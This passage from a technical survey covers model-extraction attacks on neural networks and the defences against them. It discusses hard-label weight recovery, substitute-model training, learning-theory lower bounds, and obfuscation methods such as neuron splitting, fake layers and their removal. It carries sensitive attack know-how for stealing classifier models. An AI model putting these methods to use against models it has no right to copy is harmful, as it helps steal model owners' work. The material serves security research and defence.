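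Carlini and colleagues thought that a simple version of the grouping would take weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer of the same architecture with 100,000 bends. The original method compares bends in pairs, and each comparison takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the layer's input width. The replacement method summarises each bend as a single direction, so a comparison needs only one multiplication per input. On 2,000 bends, this reduced the time from 847 hours to about a minute. The attacker still has to do the cubic computation, but once per bend instead of once per pair.

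With the grouping under control, the queries become the larger expense. The new method recovered signatures from labels alone in a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons:

| Layer | Queries | Hours | Neurons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 million | 0.05 | 64 of 64 |
| Second | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 64 of 64 |
| Third | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 26 of 64 |

Recovering the second layer took almost 90 times as many queries as recovering the first. At $1 per 1,000, the queries needed to recover part of the third layer would have cost $4.9 million.

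### Neurons that almost never switch

A polynomial bound also holds only if the attacker can find every neuron's critical points with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this condition fails in deep networks because some neurons, which they call "persistent", are active at almost every input. They use "dead" for neurons that are almost never active.

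They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fed them random inputs, and recorded the probability of the rarest neuron state in each layer. This probability fell exponentially with depth. They also found that the number of bends the attack discovers for a neuron is proportional to how often the neuron switches. If a neuron is inactive at one input in a billion, the attacker needs on the order of a billion random inputs to see it switch once. These measurements do not prove that every deep network behaves this way, but they make it hard to defend calling the 2024 attack "polynomial".

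A dead neuron can be left out of the copy because it contributes nothing. Canales-Martínez and colleagues thought that persistent neurons were nearly harmless too, since the rest of the copy could absorb them, and Liu and colleagues take a similar view. Ito and colleagues disagree, and a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that the first layer contains A = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100), and that they feed a second-layer neuron:

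C = ReLU(A + 0.5P − 60)

P is active at any ordinary input, so the attacker finds only A. Where A is active, C's boundary is 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 11. A neuron that depended on A alone would have a boundary with coefficients in the ratio 2:1, so no weight on A can produce this boundary. Where A is inactive, C's boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 20, but an attacker who knows only about A would expect no boundary there. The copy's second layer can't compute P's contribution itself because it doesn't receive x₁ and x₂.

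To measure the damage, Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and recovered the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error in the signatures only up to a point. The remaining error fell by a factor of 2 to 3 each time the width doubled, so extra width again helps the attacker.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, fits C to A and the raw inputs together. The attacker looks for an expression u × A + t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ that matches both boundaries. The one where A is inactive requires t₁ = t₂, and the other then requires u to be twice as large. Up to a common scale, the result is

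C = ReLU(A + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 10)

P no longer appears as a neuron, and the copy is exact wherever P is active. The copy can be wrong only if x₁ + x₂ is below −100. In a deeper layer, the previous layer's outputs replace the raw inputs.

If a network has n persistent and m dead neurons, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is right with probability at least

1 − (n + m) × ε

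With twenty such neurons and an ε of one in a billion, it is wrong on at most 20 inputs in a billion. This bound holds for inputs drawn from the distribution the attacker used, but someone who searches for the exceptions may find them. In tests on a layer with up to 13 persistent neurons, the recovered weights spanned the same space as the true ones to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

Ito and colleagues called both their attack and the one from 2024 entirely theoretical because both assume that the attacker can locate bends without error. That description no longer fully holds, since their later paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), uses cross-layer extraction in a complete attack on trained networks from labels alone. The attack determines the signs from bends it has already collected, without dedicated queries, and got 506 of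 510 right in a network with hidden layers of 128 neurons. The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of random noise inputs. Agreement on real images of digits may differ.

### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

Convolutional networks have far more neurons than the fully connected ones in these experiments, but many of the neurons share the same weights. In a fully connected network, the attacker needs at least two bends from the same neuron. The 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues uses the shared weights to pool bends from neurons that apply the same convolutional filter at different positions.

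Using only labels, this method recovered both convolutional layers of a LeNet-5 with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. It took 12.7 hours and 2.1 billion queries, and the largest weight error was about 10⁻¹¹. The first convolutional layer has 4,704 neurons, but they share six filters, so counting neurons greatly overstates how much protection a convolutional layer provides.

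An earlier attack on the same architecture used raw outputs and needed 164 million queries, about a thirteenth as many. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a service can make weight recovery take several times as many queries by returning less information, without adding computation to the network.

Keeping the added layers secret would hinder most of these attacks at first, but it is a weak defence. Some work already addresses unknown architectures, and cross-layer extraction reveals how many persistent and dead neurons a layer contains.

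Rounding error is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. It stopped Liu and colleagues at the seventh layer even with 64-bit outputs, and hard labels make precise measurements even more difficult. The number of queries is another such obstacle, since label-only attacks used billions of queries on networks far smaller than a modern image classifier.

### Would parasitic layers create any of these obstacles?

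Nobody appears to have run these attacks on a network with parasites, so any answer is an inference from results on other networks.

The units in each channel of a parasite share a filter, so they also share a sign. No layer has more than two channels, so an exhaustive sign search has to try at most four combinations per layer. An attacker who recognises the parasite as convolutional could therefore use the method from 2020. If each unit's sign had to be searched separately, the search would be infeasible, because the widest layers have 512 ReLU units and so 2⁵¹² possible combinations.

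The number of added neurons gives the owner only a modest advantage. Even if the attacker's work grew with the cube of the total number of ReLU units in LeNet-5, the illustrative rate, adding one parasite would increase that work by a factor of only about 2.1, while increasing the number of multiplications the owner performs by a factor of 1.18.

A parasite seems most likely to help the defender by worsening the attacker's rounding error. LeNet-5 has four hidden layers, and a parasite would raise that to eight, about the depth at which the attack by Liu and colleagues began to fail. Some of the new corners would also lie very close to old ones, forcing the attacker to take shorter steps. The problem is worse with hard labels, because the attacker must avoid walking past two bends at once.

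How much this adds is uncertain. The parasite does not make the layers before it any deeper. Inside the parasite, each filter weight is applied at up to 256 positions, so the attacker can measure it many times and average out some of the error. Four such layers therefore probably reduce the attacker's precision less than four ordinary layers would.

A parasite can also contain persistent neurons. Its inputs come from a ReLU and are never negative, so a unit with mostly positive weights or a large enough bias is almost always active. If every unit in a layer is like this, the layer is linear and the attacker can ignore it. If only some are, attacks from before 2025 could have difficulty, and cross-layer extraction is the natural response.

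An owner might even design neurons that switch as rarely as possible, but these would be hard to find without protecting the network much. If a neuron is inactive on one input in a billion, the attacker needs about a billion random inputs to find one where it switches off, but a copy that treats it as always active is wrong on at most one input in a billion. If the neuron switched more often, the copy could be wrong on more inputs, but the neuron would also be easier to find.

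## What a change that preserves the function cannot prevent

Neurons that are hard to find or measure don't hinder an attacker who trains a substitute model. A short proof shows that this attack takes exactly as much effort as before if the owner's change leaves every answer the same.

### The identical-answers argument

Let T be the original network and T′ the protected one, with T′(x) = T(x) for every input x. In an attack that uses only queries, the attacker picks an input, reads the answer, uses it to pick the next input, and eventually outputs a copy. Suppose the attacker runs the same procedure against both networks.

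- The attacker picks the first input before seeing any answer, so it is the same in both runs, and both networks give the same answer to it.
- The attacker picks each later input on the basis of the answers so far. If those answers match, the next input matches, and so does the answer to it.

The two runs are therefore identical at every step, so they take the same number of queries and the same computation, and they end with the same copy. If the attacker makes random choices, this holds for every possible sequence of coin flips, so the average effort and the chance of success don't change. The attacker's factor a is exactly 1, however many layers the owner has added.

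The proof does not involve substitute models, so it also covers weight recovery. An attacker who can extract a functionally equivalent copy of T can take the same steps against T′ and get the same copy, which is also equivalent to T′. The extra layers can hinder the attacker only by misleading them about the architecture. An attacker who knows that T′ has nine layers may waste time looking for a layer that adds no corners, but one who tries T's layout will succeed as before.

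The proof holds only if "answer" includes everything the attacker observes. If T′ takes longer to reply, the delay is a side channel. Two mathematically equivalent networks may differ in the last digit of their outputs when run on a real computer. The proof also assumes that a query takes the attacker the same effort in both runs, which is why requiring a computational puzzle before the service replies can increase that effort without changing any answer.

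### When the answers change slightly

Parasitic layers do change some answers, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. A weaker result does. The copy C can be wrong on an input only if T′ is wrong there or C disagrees with T′, so

accuracy of C ≥ accuracy of T′ − (1 − fidelity of C to T′)

LeNet with one parasite after its second convolution was at least 98.5% accurate on handwritten digits, so a copy that agrees with it on 98% of the test images must be at least 96.5% accurate. The owner wants the protected model to stay accurate, and a copy that closely agrees with an accurate model is also accurate.

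It is harder to prove that reaching 98% fidelity takes no more queries than before. If T′ gives a different label from T on 0.5% of inputs, about 50 of 10,000 stored answers change. Training usually still works with that many changed labels, but carefully chosen changes could do more damage.

Such a distortion also affects customers. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, compare the effects on customers and on the attacker for a two-class classifier. They define the owner's utility as the share of queries that still get the original model's label, and the attacker's utility as the share of test inputs on which the copy matches the original model.

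One analysis covers a server that flips a coin to choose the label whenever an input falls in a region containing a fraction 2ε of the queries. Half of these labels are wrong, so the owner's utility is 1 − ε. From the answers, the attacker can't tell the original model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the region. If the attacker picks one of the two at random, its utility is either 1 or 1 − 2ε, which averages 1 − ε, so the attacker loses as much on average as the owner.

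This equality assumes that the attacker queries at random, gets only labels, and fits a model of the same type as the owner's. Other distortions can favour either party. In one simulation by Xian and colleagues, the owner's utility fell to 0.86 and the attacker's only to 0.92. In another, the owner's utility was 0.98 and the attacker's was 0.90, but nearly all of that attacker's queries belonged to one class, which a better-informed attacker would avoid.

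A fixed near-identity layer is a weaker defence than coin flips, because the attacker can learn its slight alterations along with everything else.

### Training a substitute model

The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, sends them to the target and stores the answers. They then choose a network and its starting weights, and adjust the weights to reduce a loss such as

loss = −Σ p(c) × log q(c)

where p(c) is the target's probability for class c, q(c) is the copy's, and the sum runs over all classes and is averaged over the stored inputs. If the service returns only a label, p is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent needs the slope of this loss with respect to the copy's own weights, which the attacker can calculate at home. The target's weights, depth and corners appear nowhere in the formula.

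The choice of inputs greatly affects how much effort an attack takes. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only labels. The table gives the fidelity of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, to the most accurate target, a related 34-layer network called ResNet-34.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
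|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the target's own kind of data | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| CINIC-10, other photographs of similar objects | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

A thousand of the right photographs were worth more to the attacker than 45,000 generated pictures.

Starting weights can matter just as much. The smallest target was SimpleNet. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 images, a SimpleNet copy with random starting weights reached 50.4% fidelity to it, while a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, reached 81.3%. The SimpleNet copy needed more than 10,000 queries to do as well. The two copies also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

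How much detail the service returns usually matters too. *DeepTracer* (2025) is mainly about watermarking, which means training a model to give telltale answers to certain secret inputs so that its owner can recognise a copy. Its experiments include copies of the same watermarked models trained on probabilities and on labels. With one attack, which selects queries from a large pool of images, the copies had these accuracies:

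| Task | Trained on probabilities | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 31.4% | 34.2% |

Withholding the probabilities hurt the attacker considerably on two tasks and not at all on the hardest one. Customers who need the probabilities lose them too.

### Whether the copy must match the target's architecture

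Extra layers could still increase the computation an attacker needs for training if a good copy had to be as deep as its target. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports that most earlier studies concluded a copy should be at least as complex as its target, but the paper's own results don't support this. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from random weights, a ResNet-34 copy reached 78.7% fidelity with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 images, while a smaller ResNet-18 copy reached 82.5%. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copy reached 93.5% and the ResNet-18 copy reached 93.4%.

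Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits the data they have, since the target may be larger than its task requires. A network padded with near-identity layers is an extreme case, because the padding adds layers without making the task harder. The attacker therefore has no reason to use a larger copy.

In the *DeepTracer* tests, the copy's accuracy also depended more on the attacker's query images than on matching the target's architecture. The target was 85.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. A copy with the same architecture reached 83.5%, and copies with four other architectures reached between 81.2% and 83.3%. When the attacker kept the matching architecture but queried with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell to 31.9%.

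Architecture mattered more on unusual inputs. The copy with the matching architecture gave the telltale answer on 83.5% of the watermark inputs, but a copy with the much deeper DenseNet-161 architecture did so on only 42.3%. In their review of 47 attack papers, Oliynyk and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same architecture. Hiding the architecture may therefore be a greater obstacle to an attacker who wants to fool the target than to one who wants a working product.

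*Attackers Can Do Better* also found that copies learn a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. With matching architectures and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones. A copy may therefore not reproduce some of the errors that a parasite introduces. The inequality above gives only a minimum, and a copy can be more accurate than its target. A ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet was 96.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for SimpleNet, probably partly because the copy was pretrained.

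### What can still become harder

An attacker can't determine a network's exact weights from queries alone anyway, and if T′ and T give identical answers, the attacker can't tell which of the two is running. This offers little protection, because someone with a network equivalent to T has little use for the exact weights of T′.

Near-exact equivalence can become harder to achieve if the change alters the function slightly. Suppose the owner adds 0.001 × g(x) to the output, where g is a very complicated function with values between −1 and 1. An attacker who needs to match T′ to within 0.0001 has to learn g, but one who can accept an error of about 0.001 can leave g out and treat it as slight noise in the training data.

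Attacks that depend on the network's structure can also become harder. The term 0.001 × g(x) would spoil the slope measurements used in weight recovery. An attacker with the model file or a side channel encounters the added operations even when they don't affect the answers.

### What theory can prove about the effort

A lower bound would show that every attack, including untried ones, needs at least a certain amount of effort. Such bounds exist for learning neural networks, and they apply to copying a network's behaviour because the learner may output any function that predicts well, whatever its architecture.

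*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves three results of this kind. In each, the unknown function f is a ReLU network with d inputs, and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of d. Each input is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The learner must find a function h that makes the average of (f(x) − h(x))² small. A learner is efficient if its running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

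The first result concerns statistical-query learners, which use averages instead of individual examples. Each query returns the average of some bounded function of the input and the answer, to within a stated tolerance. Noisy gradient descent and most other methods with proven guarantees work this way. For networks with two hidden layers, such a learner needs either more queries than any fixed power of d or an extremely fine tolerance. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption, but its queries are requests for averages, so it does not translate into a number of calls to a prediction service.

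The hard networks compute functions of bits, such as parity, which is 1 if a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer can compute parity by adding up the chosen bits and passing the sum through a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. Since the inputs are normally distributed numbers, the network first has to turn positive numbers into 1 and negative ones into 0. A ReLU network can't jump at zero, so another component detects inputs too close to zero and, in nearly all such cases, forces the output to 0. An earlier construction by Daniely and Vardi needed two extra hidden layers for this conversion. Chen and colleagues used one, for a total of two hidden layers.

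As they point out, a learner who sees individual examples can still find the secret subset by solving linear equations. Their second result prevents this by using a problem from cryptography called learning with rounding. If the secret numbers are (3, 5) and the input is (2, 4), multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The learner sees this remainder only after it is rounded to one of four levels, so 2, 3 and 4 all look the same. With many secret numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from such rounded answers. An efficient learner for networks with two hidden layers would yield an algorithm for this problem that is only slightly slower than efficient, and cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists.

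Neither result covers a learner that can choose its inputs, as a real attacker can. The third result does, and its learner also sees the exact outputs. The hard networks in this result compute pseudorandom functions, whose values look random to anyone without a secret key. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography, six hidden layers are enough to defeat every efficient learner. The same conclusion holds for some fixed depth, which the paper doesn't specify, if a problem called learning with errors is hard.

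Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) later proved in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn, but only when each answer includes a little random noise. Their proof assumes that finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard even for quantum computers.

| What the learner gets | Hidden layers | Unproved assumption | Source |
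|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate averages | 2 | None | Chen and colleagues |
| Random inputs, exact answers | 2 | Learning with rounding is hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Random inputs, slightly noisy answers | 1 | Lattice problems are hard | Li and colleagues |
| Chosen inputs, exact answers | 6 | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Chen and colleagues |

The last row is the closest to extraction through a prediction service. An efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer from chosen inputs and exact answers, so depth matters in this setting. If the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, the weight-recovery attacks that run in polynomial time must fail on some networks with six hidden layers. This is consistent with their running time because they assume that the attacker can find each neuron's corners in a reasonable number of queries.

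### A hard class can contain easy networks

Making a network deeper without changing its answers does not protect it from an algorithm that could already copy it. Suppose an owner takes a network with one hidden layer and adds five layers that copy their input exactly. The network now has six hidden layers and belongs to the class that, according to these theorems, no efficient algorithm can learn as a whole. The algorithm for one hidden layer still copies it with the same effort, because its answers haven't changed.

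The theorem rules out an efficient method that works on every network in the class. An attacker only needs a method that works on one network, and worst-case hardness does not establish how hard that network is to extract. The proof uses the extra depth to fit in a pseudorandom function, whereas a near-identity layer adds depth but barely changes its input.

There is also good reason to think that ordinary classifiers are far from the hardest networks to copy. The owner trained the network by gradient descent on labelled examples, so gradient descent can learn the task from examples of that kind, and the attacker can get labels from the target. Someone who builds a network to compute a pseudorandom function instead sets its weights from a secret key. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient training on examples would produce a copy that does much better than guessing on new inputs.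 The ResNet-18 in the first table, by contrast, agreed with its target on 82.7% of test images after only 1,000 labels. This doesn't prove that a classifier's mistakes are easy to copy, and the experiments suggest that many of them aren't.

The bounds are also asymptotic, so they don't give a minimum number of queries for, say, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, even if it were one of the hard networks.

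### Why adding layers is not like adding rounds to a cipher

Adding rounds to a cipher generally makes it harder to break. Ito and colleagues point out that a block cipher, like a ReLU network, alternates between linear and nonlinear steps. The cipher's nonlinear steps are its S-boxes, small tables that replace one group of bits with another. In AES, the most widely used block cipher, the tables and the linear steps are public and only the key is secret. A network's owner usually keeps all the weights secret, which might seem to make the network harder to break than the cipher.

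The difference lies in what happens to a small change in the input. A cipher's designers make sure that flipping even one bit alters the inputs of many S-boxes, so the effect on the output follows no simple rule. In a ReLU network, a small enough step δ from almost any input x leaves every neuron on or off as it was, and then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Fₓδ

Fₓ is a matrix of slopes. For a network with three linear steps, it is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where each W contains one layer's weights and each D keeps the active neurons and sets the others to zero. Ito and colleagues call this local linearity one of the main reasons polynomial-time extraction is possible.

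An exact identity layer adds a factor to this product without changing its value. A near-identity layer changes the slopes slightly, but the output is still linear for small enough steps. A cipher round is meant to destroy the simple relation between input and output, whereas a parasite must preserve that relation closely enough to keep the classifier accurate.

Customers need similar images to get similar answers, and that regularity lets a substitute model trained on a few thousand answers predict the rest. Making the network behave more like a cipher would remove the regularity, but it would also make the classifier useless, because two photographs of the same cat that differ in one pixel would get unrelated answers.

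## Extra neurons and layers when the attacker has the model file

An attacker who has the model file can run the network as it is, without collecting answers from it first. Their effort goes into other uses, such as moving the network to another program, training it for a new task, computing the gradients needed for adversarial examples, or altering the weights so that the owner can't recognise them. Added computation can hinder these uses if the attacker can't separate it from the original network, or if changing the network breaks it.

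The owner adds parasitic layers after training the target network, so an attacker who deletes one and connects its input to its output gets the original network back.

Exact identity layers are just as easy to remove. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra et al., 2020) gives an algorithm that looks for ReLU neurons that stay active or stay inactive over a given range of inputs. If every neuron in a layer is always active, the layer is linear, and the algorithm merges it into the next one without changing the network's output for any input in that range.

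### Splitting a neuron to make the network fragile

*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes extra neurons designed specifically to counter an attacker who has the model file. The attacker might disguise the stolen network by adding noise to its weights, training it further or distilling it. Ordinary networks tolerate small changes to their weights, so the disguised copy would still work. The extra neurons are meant to make it fail, so that the thief has to leave the weights unchanged and the owner can prove the theft by comparing them.

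Their method relies on the fact that ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z) for any positive α. The owner picks an α between 0 and 1 and replaces a neuron N with two neurons, one computing αN and the other (1 − α)N. To do this, the owner multiplies N's incoming weights and bias by α for one part and by 1 − α for the other. The outgoing weights p and q of the two parts then have to satisfy

α × p + (1 − α) × q = N's original outgoing weight

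This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. The owner picks one in which p and q are very large and have opposite signs.

For example, neuron A in the earlier network with two inputs computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3. With α = 0.001, the owner can choose p = 1,002,000 and q = −1,000:

0.001 × 1,002,000 + 0.999 × (−1,000) = 1,002 − 999 = 3

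At the input (1, 0), the network still returns 4. If an attacker raises p by 1%, A's contribution becomes 1,012.02 − 999 = 13.02, and the network returns 14.02. Raising the original weight of 3 by 1% would make the network return 4.03.

For a whole layer, Szentannai and colleagues solve one set of equations for each neuron in the next layer, with each equation summing the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Under ReLU, this method guarantees the same outputs only if the original neurons' vectors of weights and biases are linearly independent, which is impossible if the layer has at least two more neurons than inputs. An owner with such a layer should instead solve the equation above separately for each neuron.

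### Deceptive neurons

Szentannai and colleagues acknowledge that splitting alone is not enough, because an attacker could recognise the parts by their biases. They therefore add deceptive neurons, whose contributions cancel out until noise disrupts the cancellation. In the simplest version, two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias but opposite outgoing weights, such as 500 and −500.

The owner can also split the deceptive neurons. Suppose three neurons compute D, 2D and 4D and have outgoing weights of 500, 250 and −250. Their contributions are 500D, 500D and −1,000D, which add up to zero. No two of them cancel, so an attacker who tests only pairs will not find these neurons.

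### What noise does to the network

The main experiments used an MNIST digit classifier with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and an accuracy of 98.4%. Szentannai and colleagues added 9, 18, 36 or 72 neurons, two thirds of them deceptive and one third from splitting. They then added random noise in proportion to each weight and averaged 25 measurements for each setting.

Noise of 5% reduced the original network's accuracy by no more than 0.2%. The protected networks began to lose accuracy at a noise ratio of about 10⁻⁷ and fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits, with noise of less than 1%. Further training was just as damaging once it had moved the weights by about 10⁻⁷ on average.

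This fragility is also a problem for the owner. Rounding a number to 32 bits can change it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value, close to the level at which accuracy starts to drop. Rounding to 16 bits can change it by about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A protected network would therefore probably fail at the reduced precision that many phones use to save time and memory.

An attacker can also disguise the weights without adding noise, by doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. Multiplying or dividing by two causes no rounding error in binary arithmetic (unless a number becomes too large or too small to store), so even a very fragile network still works. The experiments show only that the network resists an attacker who changes its weights blindly.

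### Counting subsets is the wrong measure

Szentannai and colleagues measure the protection by how many groups of neurons an attacker would have to check to find the deceptive ones. The network with 36 added neurons has 44 in each hidden layer. If one of these layers contains a single deceptive pair, the attacker has only 946 pairs to check. If the owner splits the deceptive neurons into a group of 22, there are about 2.1 × 10¹² possible groups. An attacker who doesn't know the group's size has to try other sizes too, and Szentannai and colleagues conclude that the work grows exponentially.

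A count of subsets is a lower bound on the attacker's effort only if no quicker test exists. One does exist here, because all the parts of a split neuron have incoming weights and biases in the same proportions. The attacker can remove the added neurons in three steps:

- Divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their combined size, so that proportional lists become identical.
- Sort the lists and merge neurons whose lists match, multiplying each outgoing weight by the size removed in the previous step and adding up the results.
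- Delete any merged neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

The two parts of A merge into one neuron with A's original effect, and the three deceptive neurons merge into one that contributes 500 − 1,000 + 500 = 0. The attacker doesn't need to know how large the groups are. Sorting 44 lists takes a few hundred comparisons, whereas there are 2.1 × 10¹² subsets to check. Because of rounding errors, the attacker has to accept very close matches instead of exact ones, but this adds little work.

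*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve. Its procedure finds the smallest network that computes exactly the same function, in time that grows only as h log h for h hidden neurons.

Yan and others tested this kind of removal with the roles reversed in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023). In their setup, a thief adds neurons to a stolen network to scramble a watermark the owner hid in its weights. The thief uses both splitting and cancelling groups. The added neurons in one layer also connect to the added neurons in the next with random weights, so the incoming weights in later layers are no longer proportional.

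This complication only means that the person removing the neurons must work through the layers in order. The inputs to the first hidden layer contain no added neurons, so the groups there are still proportional. Merging them makes the groups in the second layer proportional again, and the same step then works for each later layer. Yan and others report that no added neurons remained after this procedure. The watermarks were still unreadable because the original scale of the weights was lost, but a model thief does not need that scale.

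*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends removal to networks whose layers branch and rejoin. The method runs the altered network on a small set of inputs, looks for neurons with redundant activations, and rewrites every later layer that receives those activations. It does not need the original network. The paper reports 100% recovery, even when the adversary combined several kinds of insertion.

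An owner might respond by making the parts' incoming weights only nearly proportional. Farrugia-Roberts shows that deciding whether a network is within a given small distance of one with at most r neurons is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. This supports a claim of hardness better than a count of subsets does. But it is a worst-case result for finding the smallest possible network, and an attacker may be satisfied with removing most of the added neurons. Farrugia-Roberts also gives a simple method that finds many of the possible merges in about h² steps.

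The owner of a fragile network can make little use of this idea anyway. When one part has an outgoing weight of 1,002,000, even a slight mismatch between the incoming weights would noticeably change the network's answers.

### The distillation test copied the wrong thing

Szentannai and colleagues also report that their method resists distillation. They fed one million random inputs to selected hidden layers of the protected network, recorded the outputs, and trained small networks to reproduce them. The table gives the highest accuracy they reached with small networks of each width.

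| Extra neurons | 32 hidden neurons in the copy | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| 18 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| 72 | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Deceptive neurons produce large values inside the network, and a copy of the hidden layers has to reproduce those values precisely enough for them to cancel later. The experiment requires the attacker to copy these layers, but a real attacker can do something easier and train a substitute on the final outputs. The defence doesn't change those outputs, so this takes exactly as much effort as it would without the defence. A real attacker can also use images of digits instead of random inputs. The paper doesn't report the same test on the unprotected network, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the extra neurons.

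### Fake layers in phone models

Some defences hide the network's structure from the programs that attackers use to read model files. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool of this kind for TensorFlow Lite, a widely used system for running neural networks on phones. A TensorFlow Lite app contains a model file, which lists the layers and their weights, and a library of compiled code that carries out the calculations. The tool rewrites both in five ways:

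- Renaming replaces the name of each layer type with a random string, so "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu".
- Parameter encapsulation moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled library.
- Neural structure obfuscation gives false sizes for the outputs of layers.
- Shortcut injection lists connections between layers that the calculation does not use.
- Extra layer injection adds layers whose outputs have no effect on the answer.

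The modified library ignores the fake parts, so the predictions on 1,000 random inputs were identical for all ten models tested. The extra layers do hardly any arithmetic. With 20 extra layers and 20 shortcuts, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds, which makes the owner's factor d about 1.01. Memory use rose by about 20%, from 62.2 to 74.8 megabytes, mostly because of the fake layers; the shortcuts added almost nothing. With 30 of each, the library and model file together grew by 3 to 60 megabytes, mainly because renaming gives every layer its own compiled code.

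The researchers tested the protection by running five existing attack tools on the ten models. Three of the tools convert a model to another format, one reads it from memory, and one looks for a similar public model that the attacker can study instead. Without protection, each tool succeeded on eight to ten of the models. With all five protection methods in place, every tool failed on every model.

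Each of the five methods alone defeated the converters and the memory reader. But the search for a similar public model, the one tool that didn't depend on reading the file format, still succeeded on eight models when the only protection was extra layers, and also on eight when it was only shortcuts. Hiding the weights reduced that to two. The extra layers therefore did little against this search.

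These tests show that programs written for ordinary files can't read the altered ones, but not how long an attacker would need to write a program that can. *ModelObfuscator* predicts that this would take "significant manual effort" but does not measure it. It also states that the tool cannot stop attacks that rely on queries. An attacker who copies the file together with its library still has a working model.

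### Reading the real network while it runs

A year later, several of the same researchers defeated their own defence. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *DynaMO* that the library has to use the correct weights when it calculates an answer, however well the file hides them. Their tool, DLModelExplorer, attaches to the running program and collects the weights.

DLModelExplorer follows each layer's name to the code that runs it. This works even if the name is random, because the library has to find the code in the same way. The tool then copies the weights as the code loads them into memory. To find fake layers, it makes each layer in turn pass its input on unchanged. If the network's answer stays the same, the layer was fake. Finally, the tool uses the sizes and values of each remaining layer's inputs and outputs to work out what operation the layer performs.

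On the ten models from the 2023 study, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weight tables, with every entry within 0.0001 of the original. It correctly judged whether a layer was real or fake 99.89% of the time and identified 98.39% of the operations. Attacking one model took 5 to 20 minutes. These experiments covered renaming, parameter encapsulation and extra layers. The researchers left out false sizes and shortcuts because they considered them even weaker. TensorFlow Lite has an official function that reveals the true sizes, and an attacker can remove a shortcut and see whether the model still works.

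For anyone who already has the tool, the extra layers add only a few minutes of computing per model.

The DynaMO defence tries to make the model's output depend on the fake layers. For example, the owner multiplies a convolution's weights and bias by 0.5 and adds a later layer that multiplies by 2 to compensate. If the attacker makes that layer pass its input on unchanged, the output changes, so the layer looks real. The owner chooses many such pairs at random, and the two halves of a pair need not be adjacent. The table compares what DLModelExplorer achieved against each defence.

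| Measure | *ModelObfuscator* | *DynaMO* |
|---|---|---|
| Weight tables recovered | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Layers correctly classified as real or fake | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operations identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |

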